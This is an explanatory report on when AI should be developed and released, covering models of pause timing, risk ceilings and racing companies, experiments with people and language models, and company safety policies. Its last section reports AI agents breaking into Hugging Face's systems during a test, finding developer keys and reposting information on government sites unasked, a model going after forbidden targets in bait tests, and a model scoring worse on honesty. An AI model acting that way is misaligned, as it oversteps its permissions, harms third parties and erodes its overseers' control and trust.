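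The best date also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill may die during a long pause, while a healthy young person will probably survive it. People with a poor quality of life have less to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom concludes that the best date moves earlier if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off. It moves later on the view that a person who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, because a failed launch would deprive the young of years that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that more years may seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

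Several commenters thought the comparison leaves out other ways to live longer, such as better medicine without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favour a longer wait. In the scenario with fast early progress and an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate before launch drops to the level expected after a successful launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, and the 40-year baseline in the main results assumes it does not happen.

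### Risk in return for economic growth

The single unit can also be economic welfare. According to Bostrom, Jones (2024) considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A simplified version has the same structure as Binder's model. Suppose consumption $c$ grows at rate $g$ while the AI runs, the yearly hazard is $\delta$, and $u(c)$ is the value of a year of life. If the planner cares about the final level of consumption and the chance of surviving to enjoy it, the AI should keep running while

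$$g\,\frac{c\,u'(c)}{u(c)} > \delta.$$

The left side is the proportional growth in the value of life, and the planner stops when it falls to the hazard.

Bostrom reports that the best running time in Jones's model is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose, for illustration, that growth is 10 percent a year, the hazard is 1 percent a year, and starting consumption is 1. If $u = 5 + \ln c$, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, and the planner runs the AI for 50 years, accepting a total extinction risk of 39 percent. If $u = 6 - 1/c$, extra consumption soon adds very little, and the planner stops after about 6 years, with a total risk of 6 percent. Both curves start at the same value and with the same slope, so a planner could easily be unsure which one describes people's preferences.

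Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more total risk if the AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. The benefit and the danger then both affect how long people live, and extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does.

According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Jones (2025) also considers how much to spend on reducing the risk. The same kind of conversion gives a rough upper limit. Someone with 40 years left who values each year at five times their yearly consumption should be willing to pay about a fifth of a year's consumption to remove a 0.1 percent risk of death. Whether a safety programme is worth its cost still depends on how much risk it removes.

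### Limits on risk and delay

A developer can set a limit on risk instead of assigning it a weight. In the example with an initial risk of 20 percent and a continuous decline of 50 percent a year, a limit of 1 percent means waiting six years. If the developer has also promised to wait no more than two years, it can't meet both limits, because the risk will still be 7.4 percent at that point. It could meet both only if the risk fell three times as fast.

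The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit of this kind, a monthly cap on each company's risk as estimated by independent assessors. Gan combines such a cap with a deadline in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, because the AI Futures Project thinks the closest rival could catch up in roughly that time if frontier development halted. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the company has at most 30 months in total.

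The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in the world. At that rate, a catastrophe would take 11 days to arrive on average. The hazard must therefore fall about 57-fold. Safety knowledge $S$ multiplies the hazard by $e^{-S}$, so the company needs

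$$S \ge \ln 57 \approx 4.05,$$

which means halving the hazard about 5.8 times.

Even if the company puts all its compute into safety research, it learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual, because of diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. That fits into 30 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive as that (17.2/30), no plan can keep both promises.

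The 0.57 figure depends on the ceiling and on how dangerous the models are. With the AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent for each of the three companies, the same calculation gives 19.3 months and a minimum productivity of 0.64. If full-speed development had a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe instead of the assumed 75 percent, and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the company would need only 10.5 months and a productivity of 0.35.

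### Learning first and then catching up

Meeting the minimum isn't enough, because a company that spends all its compute on safety never builds the final model. Gan proposes a plan that builds the model and still comes close to the minimum. For the first 12 months, the company stops capability research and puts all its compute into safety. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

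The plan relies on the company's total compute quadrupling in a year. By the second phase, capability research needs only an eighth of the total, down from half, which leaves seven eighths for safety research. Knowledge from the first year lowers the hazard of every later model, and safety researchers keep adding to it while the models improve.

This plan meets the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. That threshold is about 21 percent above the minimum of 0.57, mainly because the minimum leaves out the danger of each step to a stronger model. In Gan's scenario, that danger doubles the hazard at the end of development, so the company has to halve the hazard one more time.

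At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Full-speed development leaves a 75 percent chance, even at the higher productivity that Gan assumes. Under the plan, customers get no compute until month 30, so they lose all the value of the company's services in the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years.

If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as Gan assumes, the plan of this type with the smallest loss to customers would need only 7.5 months of learning, and they would lose 4.1 percent of five-year value. Without that knowledge, it has to ask customers to give up more, so that the promise holds even if research turns out to be much less productive. Measuring that productivity would therefore help customers as well as safety researchers.

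Gan's plan pauses at the beginning, while Bostrom favours a pause near the end. The disagreement comes down to whether safety research on weak models helps with strong ones. Gan compares different starting dates for a 12-month pause in which the compute from capability research goes to safety. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row of this table:

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
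|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A late pause is clearly better only if research becomes much more productive and much of the early knowledge stops being useful. Even then, it lowers the risk by only about three points more than a pause at the start. The harm from waiting too long can be greater than that gain. With the usual share of compute for safety, a pause that starts after month 15.9 increases the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to benefit from new knowledge. In Bostrom's model, a late pause doesn't carry this danger because a finished system causes no harm until its launch. Bostrom's late pause therefore looks better if a company can safely contain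 a powerful system while testing it, and Gan's early pause looks better if the system can cause a catastrophe inside the company.

Minimizing total risk and obeying a monthly ceiling are different aims. The pause at month 0 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, but the hazard still exceeds the ceiling in some months. A regulator that enforced the ceiling would have to reject this pause, though one that judged plans by total risk might accept it.

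A regulator that sets a fixed pause or a fixed ceiling also commits itself before it knows how dangerous the technology is. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo study rules that respond to what people learn. According to Gan's summary in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, they show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. This addresses a weakness in Bostrom's testing model, where the developer has to know how likely a dangerous system is to fail each test, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty in Gan's model about how much protection safety research provides.

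### What the rate and the ceiling conceal

Both approaches require a judgment about how much risk is worth taking. In the life-year calculations, people make this judgment when they choose the rates. The seemingly technical choice of a 3 percent discount rate lowers the threshold for launching from 97 to 44 percent. Using human mortality instead of extinction risk as the background hazard shortens the wait from 9.2 to 2.9 years in the first example. People who disagree about the release date may be disagreeing about whether future generations count, and they can't tell this from the result alone.

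A limit implies a similar judgment, which can be calculated by working backwards. In the same example, a developer that limits risk to 1 percent launches at the time that would be best if background mortality were 0.5 percent a year. Since actual mortality is 2.5 percent, the developer gives deaths during the wait about a fifth of the weight that Binder's condition implies. Someone who cares about future generations may think that weight is right, but it isn't apparent from the 1 percent limit alone.

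A monthly ceiling also doesn't show how much total risk it allows. If the three companies in Gan's scenario stayed exactly at their combined ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The learning plan leads to a much lower total risk because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator that wants to limit total risk should therefore set a ceiling on it too.

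Gan set the risk ceiling at the level that would take exactly 12 months of delay to reach if safety research were as productive as assumed. Gan did not base it on how much risk people should bear. The 12 months is the estimated time a rival would need to catch up, so with a smaller lead, the same method would have produced a higher ceiling.

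## How rivals change the choice between speed and safety

The release-timing models so far have mostly had one decision maker. A real developer also has rivals, and they push it towards speed for two reasons. A faster company is more likely to win the customers and investment that its rivals also want. And if a rushed system causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone, so the company that built it bears only part of that harm.

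Suppose three equal companies would each lose everything in a catastrophe, and one of them can finish a month sooner by raising the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Its rivals would bear two thirds of the industry's added expected loss. Finishing sooner might also raise the company's chance of winning the market from 33 to 36 percent, entirely at its rivals' expense. A single owner of all three companies would count the whole loss and ignore which company was more likely to win, so it would choose a slower and safer point on the same frontier.

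### Why a safety breakthrough may not reduce risk

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this kind of competition. A safety breakthrough moves the frontier between safety and performance outward, so a company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But the company can also use the breakthrough to build a more powerful system at the old level of risk. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, notes that risk compensation usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, as with seatbelts, but that competition between companies can cancel all of it.

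A small example shows how. Suppose two companies choose performance levels $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each causes a disaster with probability $p/A$, where a larger $A$ means better safety methods. Each company's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster at either company leaves both with nothing. Company 1 maximizes

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}\left(1-\frac{p_1}{A}\right)\left(1-\frac{p_2}{A}\right),$$

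and company 2 does the same with the numbers swapped. In equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its choice alone, each accepts a one in three risk of disaster, whatever the value of $A$. Doubling $A$ lets both companies double their performance at the same risk, and because only relative performance affects who wins, they face the same choice as before. If they could make a binding agreement, both would choose very low performance, since each would still have an even chance of winning.

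The result changes if companies reach a limit beyond which more performance is impossible or far too expensive. In the next table, that limit is 50.

| Quality of safety methods ($A$) | Performance of each company | Risk from each company | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 33% | 44% |
| 150 | 50 | 33% | 44% |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 56% |
| 400 | 50 | 12.5% | 77% |

The improvement from 100 to 150 does not reduce the risk. Beyond 150, the companies can't turn better methods into more performance, so every further improvement lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation surprisingly concludes that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at their performance limit. More careful companies still have room to speed up, so only a large breakthrough is sure to make them safer.

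This conclusion depends on the limit staying fixed. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that safety research could also help developers push the limit outward, which would bring back some risk compensation. In some versions of the model, a breakthrough even raises total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group thinks are very unlikely to hold.

### Cheaper compute and subsidies

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the cost of compute. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$:

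$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $s$ is the company's odds of avoiding a disaster, so $s=4$ means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponent $\theta$ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Multiplying both amounts of compute by $c$ multiplies the odds by $c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. If $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, doubling both amounts lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 74 percent when $\theta=2$, but raises it to 83 percent when $\theta=0.5$. For identical companies, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price improves safety exactly when $\theta > \alpha/\beta$.

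A large enough subsidy to one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a modest subsidy to a slightly more cautious company often makes a disaster more likely, because its rival cuts back on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them. They also assume that performance matters only for winning, so a heavily subsidized company has no other reason to keep speeding up.

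### The prize and the shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each of the two pressures contributes. Three companies face the same 18-month scenario as in Gan's single-company model, and each chooses a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three companies' stakes, and arriving earlier makes a company more likely to win a commercial prize.

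Let $V$ be the extra cumulative hazard that a company will accept to finish one month sooner. With $N$ equal companies, a monthly discount rate $r$, and a gain $b$ from better odds, as a share of the company's stake,

$$V = N\,(r+b).$$

The company multiplies its gains by $N$ because it counts only one $N$th of the hazard it adds. In Gan's calibration, $r$ is 0.25 percent and $b$ comes to about 2.5 percent.

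| What influences each company | Hazard it accepts per month saved |
|---|---|
| Prize and shared hazard | 8.3% |
| Prize only | 2.8% |
| Shared hazard only | 0.75% |
| Neither, because a common rule sets the pace | 0.25% |

Under the common rule, development takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 percent instead of 75 percent. Removing the prize first closes over 90 percent of this gap in risk. Removing it when the companies already count all the hazard they add closes less. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk.

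These percentages are weak evidence about real companies. Gan assumes that companies spend half their compute on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes them choose that share. Anything else that makes real companies hurry, such as executives who think the risk is much lower than 75 percent, would therefore count as part of the contest. The method also fails if development takes less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because then no contest of this kind makes companies choose the assumed share.

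The model helps separate policies that affect speed from those that affect only safety work. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before, because each still gains as much by hurrying. Even if every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, the risk in the model would drop only from 75 to 54 percent. If companies immediately published every capability finding, both pressures would disappear, because nobody could get ahead and each company's research would advance everyone's systems. Real open-source releases are delayed and leave some research private, so their effect would be smaller.

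### More companies and more resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how the number of companies affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, which makes both an early arrival of AGI and a catastrophe more likely.

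When more than a critical number of companies compete, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose five companies compete for a prize of 100, and each would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 40 percent whether or not one particular company takes part. That company expects to lose 80 if it stays out. If it races, it has a one in five chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe, so it expects to lose 68. It therefore races, although it would prefer that nobody did. This may help explain why some executives warn about AI and call for regulation but still invest billions in it.

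Extra resources for every company always bring AGI closer, but they reduce the risk only when the number of companies is below the critical number, and increase it above that. Restricting compute could therefore backfire in a market with few companies. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a policy might limit the number of companies and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a similar reversal depends instead on the technology, specifically on how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. A regulator would need to know about both the number of companies and the technology before deciding whether to make compute scarcer.

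Gan agrees that adding companies raises the total risk, but not that it always makes each company race harder. Each company races harder if the industry's hazard at a given research share stays the same regardless of the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own full hazard, the companies may all reduce their research shares, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

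### When a slower pace can last

Companies in these models choose once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time while watching each other, which makes restraint easier to sustain. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than the companies' top speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below it. Once the more advanced company passes it, both face a hazard that can grow with how far that company is above the threshold. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

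Pacing means advancing together along the threshold. Suppose profits grow by 4 percent a year if both companies race, and the threshold moves at half their top speed, so pacing gives growth of 2 percent. Both then do better by pacing if racing carries a hazard above 2 percent a year. Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges:

- At low hazard, the companies race and cannot sustain pacing.
- At intermediate hazard, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
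- At high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In this model, only the leading company's capability creates danger, so a leader that pauses makes both companies safer, at least until its rival catches up. When the hazard is high, the leader can value this safety more than a longer lead. When the hazard is intermediate, two companies with the same technology and preferences may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do.

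This result is less bleak than that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues because the two models give companies different opportunities to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can resume racing as soon as it sees its rival move ahead, so it risks little by pausing. If new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a rival can build up a lead before anyone reacts, and a slower pace becomes harder to sustain. Outside checks on unreleased models could therefore slow a race even if they didn't directly make the models safer.

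Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress favours pacing, whereas in the safety-performance model companies may use up the benefit by taking more risk. The results differ because the models cover different kinds of progress. If the threshold rises faster, companies can grow faster without taking any risk. But if an advance makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold, the hazard falls, which favours racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Both models therefore allow for risk compensation when safety research makes recklessness less dangerous.

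The effect of one company's restraint is less clear. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if one company credibly commits to a safer pace. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so risk falls less than it would under a common rule, and under other prize structures they may not slow down at all. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind its rival races until it catches up. Whether a voluntary slowdown spreads therefore depends on how the prize is shared, who is ahead and whether rivals believe the slowdown will last.

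### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to try first

Competition can also make companies too slow to release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two companies that can each release a system now or test it privately and decide later. An early release wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the system is safe. A company can withdraw an unsafe system and pays for only part of the harm. The two systems' risks are related because the companies build them with similar methods.

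If private tests are accurate, the companies would earn the most in total by waiting, but each may release early to avoid being second. This temptation is stronger when their technology is similar, because similar systems are more likely to both be safe, and being first is most valuable when the rival's system would also have worked. Sometimes each company would wait if it expected the other to wait, and both release early only because each fears the other will release first.

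If tests are inaccurate and the systems are very similar, each company can instead learn from its rival's release. Suppose a company that releases early loses 10 on average, before counting the information from the release, which is worth 8 to each company. If one company released early, the two would gain 6 in total, but the releasing company would lose 2, so neither releases early. Choi and colleagues find that as the probability of an unsafe system rises, competition first causes premature releases, then too few early releases, and finally makes no difference because nobody would release early anyway.

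Companies can learn from a rival's failure only if they survive it. They may survive a rival's faulty medical advice or security flaw, but not a catastrophe that ends the industry, which is the case the other models cover.

Choi and colleagues also show why making companies pay for harm may not be enough. For a company without rivals, private and public interests agree if the company bears the same share of the total harm as it receives of the total benefit, which is its profit plus the benefit to consumers. If consumers gain twice as much as the company earns, it should pay a third of the total harm. With two companies, the same rule aligns their joint interest with the public's, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other.

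### People in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

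The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The next table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, if each player sticks to one choice.

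| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 60 and 90 percent, always playing Safe is better than always playing Unsafe against a Safe rival, but worse against an Unsafe one.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no clear difference, with about 56 percent of choices Unsafe in both groups. People's choices among gambles before the race also did not predict how they played. The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always plays Safe, choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the prize. Expected earnings from doing so are 103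 units when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent, compared with 59 from never choosing Unsafe.

The researchers later added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other groups. But they collected the groups' data at different times, and 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences were no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

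The clearest pattern in an exploratory analysis was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an Unsafe choice, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice rose with the player's lead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations shows that one move caused the next.

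The experiment tests how people respond to a prize more than how they respond to the risk of shared harm, because a setback hurt only the winner. A company's managers would also have far more money at stake, more information and more time to think than the participants did. Still, the results are some evidence that a rival's conduct can matter more than a person's general attitude to risk.

### Language models in the same race

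In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human data from the same game and reproduced the main published estimates almost exactly. They then had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time, compared with 56 percent for people.

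GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human rate, at 54 percent, but it apparently chose for different reasons. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight in a statistical model of people's choices, but 7 percent in a model of GPT-5.4-nano's choices. A single instruction about the company executive's attitude to risk could change a language model's rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

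Pham and colleagues checked whether a language model could follow the game at all. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, questions about the rules and the state of play:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Updating the state of the race after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen's choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story around the game affected how often Qwen chose Unsafe when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. A player who understood the rules would have no reason to do this. Qwen was not among the seven models in the main comparison, so those models may not have been as confused, but their choices alone don't show that they understood the game. Pham and colleagues therefore treat their results as exploratory and don't offer language models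 as substitutes for human participants.

### What one company's weights leave out

An analyst who asks a company's executives about safety and capability without mentioning rivals could get honest, consistent answers and still predict the company's conduct badly. In Gan's model, a company with the same preferences accepts 33 times as much hazard to save a month in a race as it would under a common rule. Weights that fit its conduct under the rule would lead an analyst to expect 69 months of development in a race, when the company would take 18. An analyst who inferred the weights from its conduct in the race would wrongly conclude that it hardly cares about safety.

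The same problem arises in the experimental game. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who cares only about expected earnings should prefer always Safe to always Unsafe if the rival is Safe, but always Unsafe if the rival is Unsafe. The player's weights are the same in both cases, so the analyst must also forecast what the rival will do, including how it will respond to the player's own choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate range, even an analyst who knew both companies' preferences perfectly could not tell from them whether the companies would race or pace.

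Asking a company how it trades safety against speed can still help if the questions describe whole outcomes, including the total risk from all companies and who wins, and if the analyst checks whether the company's exchange rate between the two changes when it falls behind. A limit on risk does not avoid the problem, because a company can relax its limit when a rival moves ahead. Some companies' policies already have clauses about competitors.

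A score may not justify a company's conduct even if it predicts it correctly. The company's stake leaves out most of the harm to everyone else, as does Gan's common rule, which maximizes the companies' joint payoff. A company may be right that slowing down alone would achieve little, but its rivals can make the same argument, and all of them might be better off under a rule that slowed everyone. That argument is therefore a better reason to seek such a rule than to accept the speed each company chooses without one.

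## How AI companies decide when to release

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published rules about what they must do before they train or release a dangerous model. Most of these rules set limits rather than weights. But each company writes its own limits and can change them, so how it acts matters as much as the wording of its rules.

### Anthropic's policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. The company also committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

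This is a form of the constraint method in which the minimum rises with capability. If $\varepsilon(c)$ is the level of safeguards that a model of capability $c$ needs, Anthropic may go ahead only when

$$s(x) \ge \varepsilon(c(x)).$$

The rule does not account for the cost of delay, so it would require a pause whether the pause cost a million dollars or a billion.

Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better safeguards. In May 2025, it began applying its third level of safeguards to some models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, at what it considers a reasonable cost. Although Anthropic called it minor, a footnote change that month narrowed the security standard for this level just as it was starting to apply. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

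Risk became harder to measure as models improved. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish. In early February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

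The other problem was that perhaps no plan could satisfy the higher limits. Anthropic had left the later safety levels largely undefined, and came to think that the safeguards it had outlined for them might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cites a RAND report that found companies can't currently protect a model's weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by this stage, but they had moved slowly.

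When no option meets a limit, a company can stop, lower the limit, or turn it into a target. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, Anthropic mostly turned limits into targets. It separated the safeguards it will pursue regardless of what other companies do from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it describes as "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". As with the reference point in the Chebyshev method, falling short of these goals counts against a plan but doesn't rule it out.

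Anthropic says that it could have kept binding limits by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. This is a fair point, because a company that openly misses an ambitious target tells the public more than one that meets a weak limit. The objection is that the old rule was supposed to matter most when it became burdensome, and Anthropic changed it before reaching that point. If rivals expect a company to drop its limits under pressure, the limits also give them less reason to hold back.

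Version 3.0 added reports on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Three smaller revisions had followed by the end of May, according to the list of versions kept by Anthropic (2026):

- Version 3.1, in April, defined the threshold for AI research more clearly, as a doubling in the rate of overall AI progress. After questions from readers, it also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.
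- Version 3.2, later that month, let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

The freedom to pause is much weaker than a duty to pause. Any company has that freedom, and knowing that Anthropic has it isn't enough for an outsider to predict what Anthropic will do.

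### Rivals in the rules

Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Google DeepMind sets what it calls critical capability levels. Since February 2025, its framework has required a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the general release of a model that has reached one of them. In September 2025, the company extended this approach to large-scale use of such models inside the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also starts from capability thresholds. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

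- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI may release such a model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This limit has no number, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model meets it. The thresholds are more precise than the limits because they describe what a model can do, which developers can test more easily than the probability of a catastrophe.

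Each of these companies has also had to decide what to do if a rival is less careful. Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI gave itself a similar option in 2025, but said it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

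These clauses make the limit depend on the gap between companies. This is defensible because a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a more reckless one. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company is ahead. If three companies each think another is slightly ahead, none has to delay.

### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release

In 2026, OpenAI slowed or stopped its work several times:

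| Date | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Offers GPT-5.6 only to customers cleared by the US government | A request from the Trump administration |
| July to August | Pauses some training for two weeks | OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face |
| August 7 | Slows development of its next model, Astra | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| August 28 | Restarts its largest training run | New security requirements were in place |
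| September 1 | Rates Astra as Critical but fit for release | Safeguards had reduced the risk sufficiently |
| September 25–26 | Pauses training of its latest models | Agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites |
| September 28 | Cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse on honesty and on staying within its task |

The summer pause began after agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

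Astra had no part in that attack. OpenAI slowed Astra because it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. OpenAI acted before it knew whether the model had passed the threshold, which gave it a safety margin against errors in its tests. Anthropic says it does the same in ambiguous cases.

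By September 1, OpenAI was sure that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and had found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI based its case for release on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with bait, Astra never went after forbidden targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards did so in 56 percent of tests.

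The 91.5 percent refusal rate would not be reassuring on its own, because if attempts were independent, an attacker with 20 tries would succeed at least once about 83 percent of the time. OpenAI also uses filters, account monitoring and restricted access, so the real protection should be better, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how much better.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the model use it monitors. If monitored work took up 30 percent of the company's compute, monitoring would take another 6 percent. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interrupt legitimate work more than it wanted at launch, and planned to adjust them afterwards. So OpenAI also weighs usefulness against safety, at least among settings it considers safe enough.

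The September pause followed reports that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In one case they found developer keys for government data, and in another they reposted public information elsewhere without being asked to. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This condition is even less specific than the one for releasing Astra.

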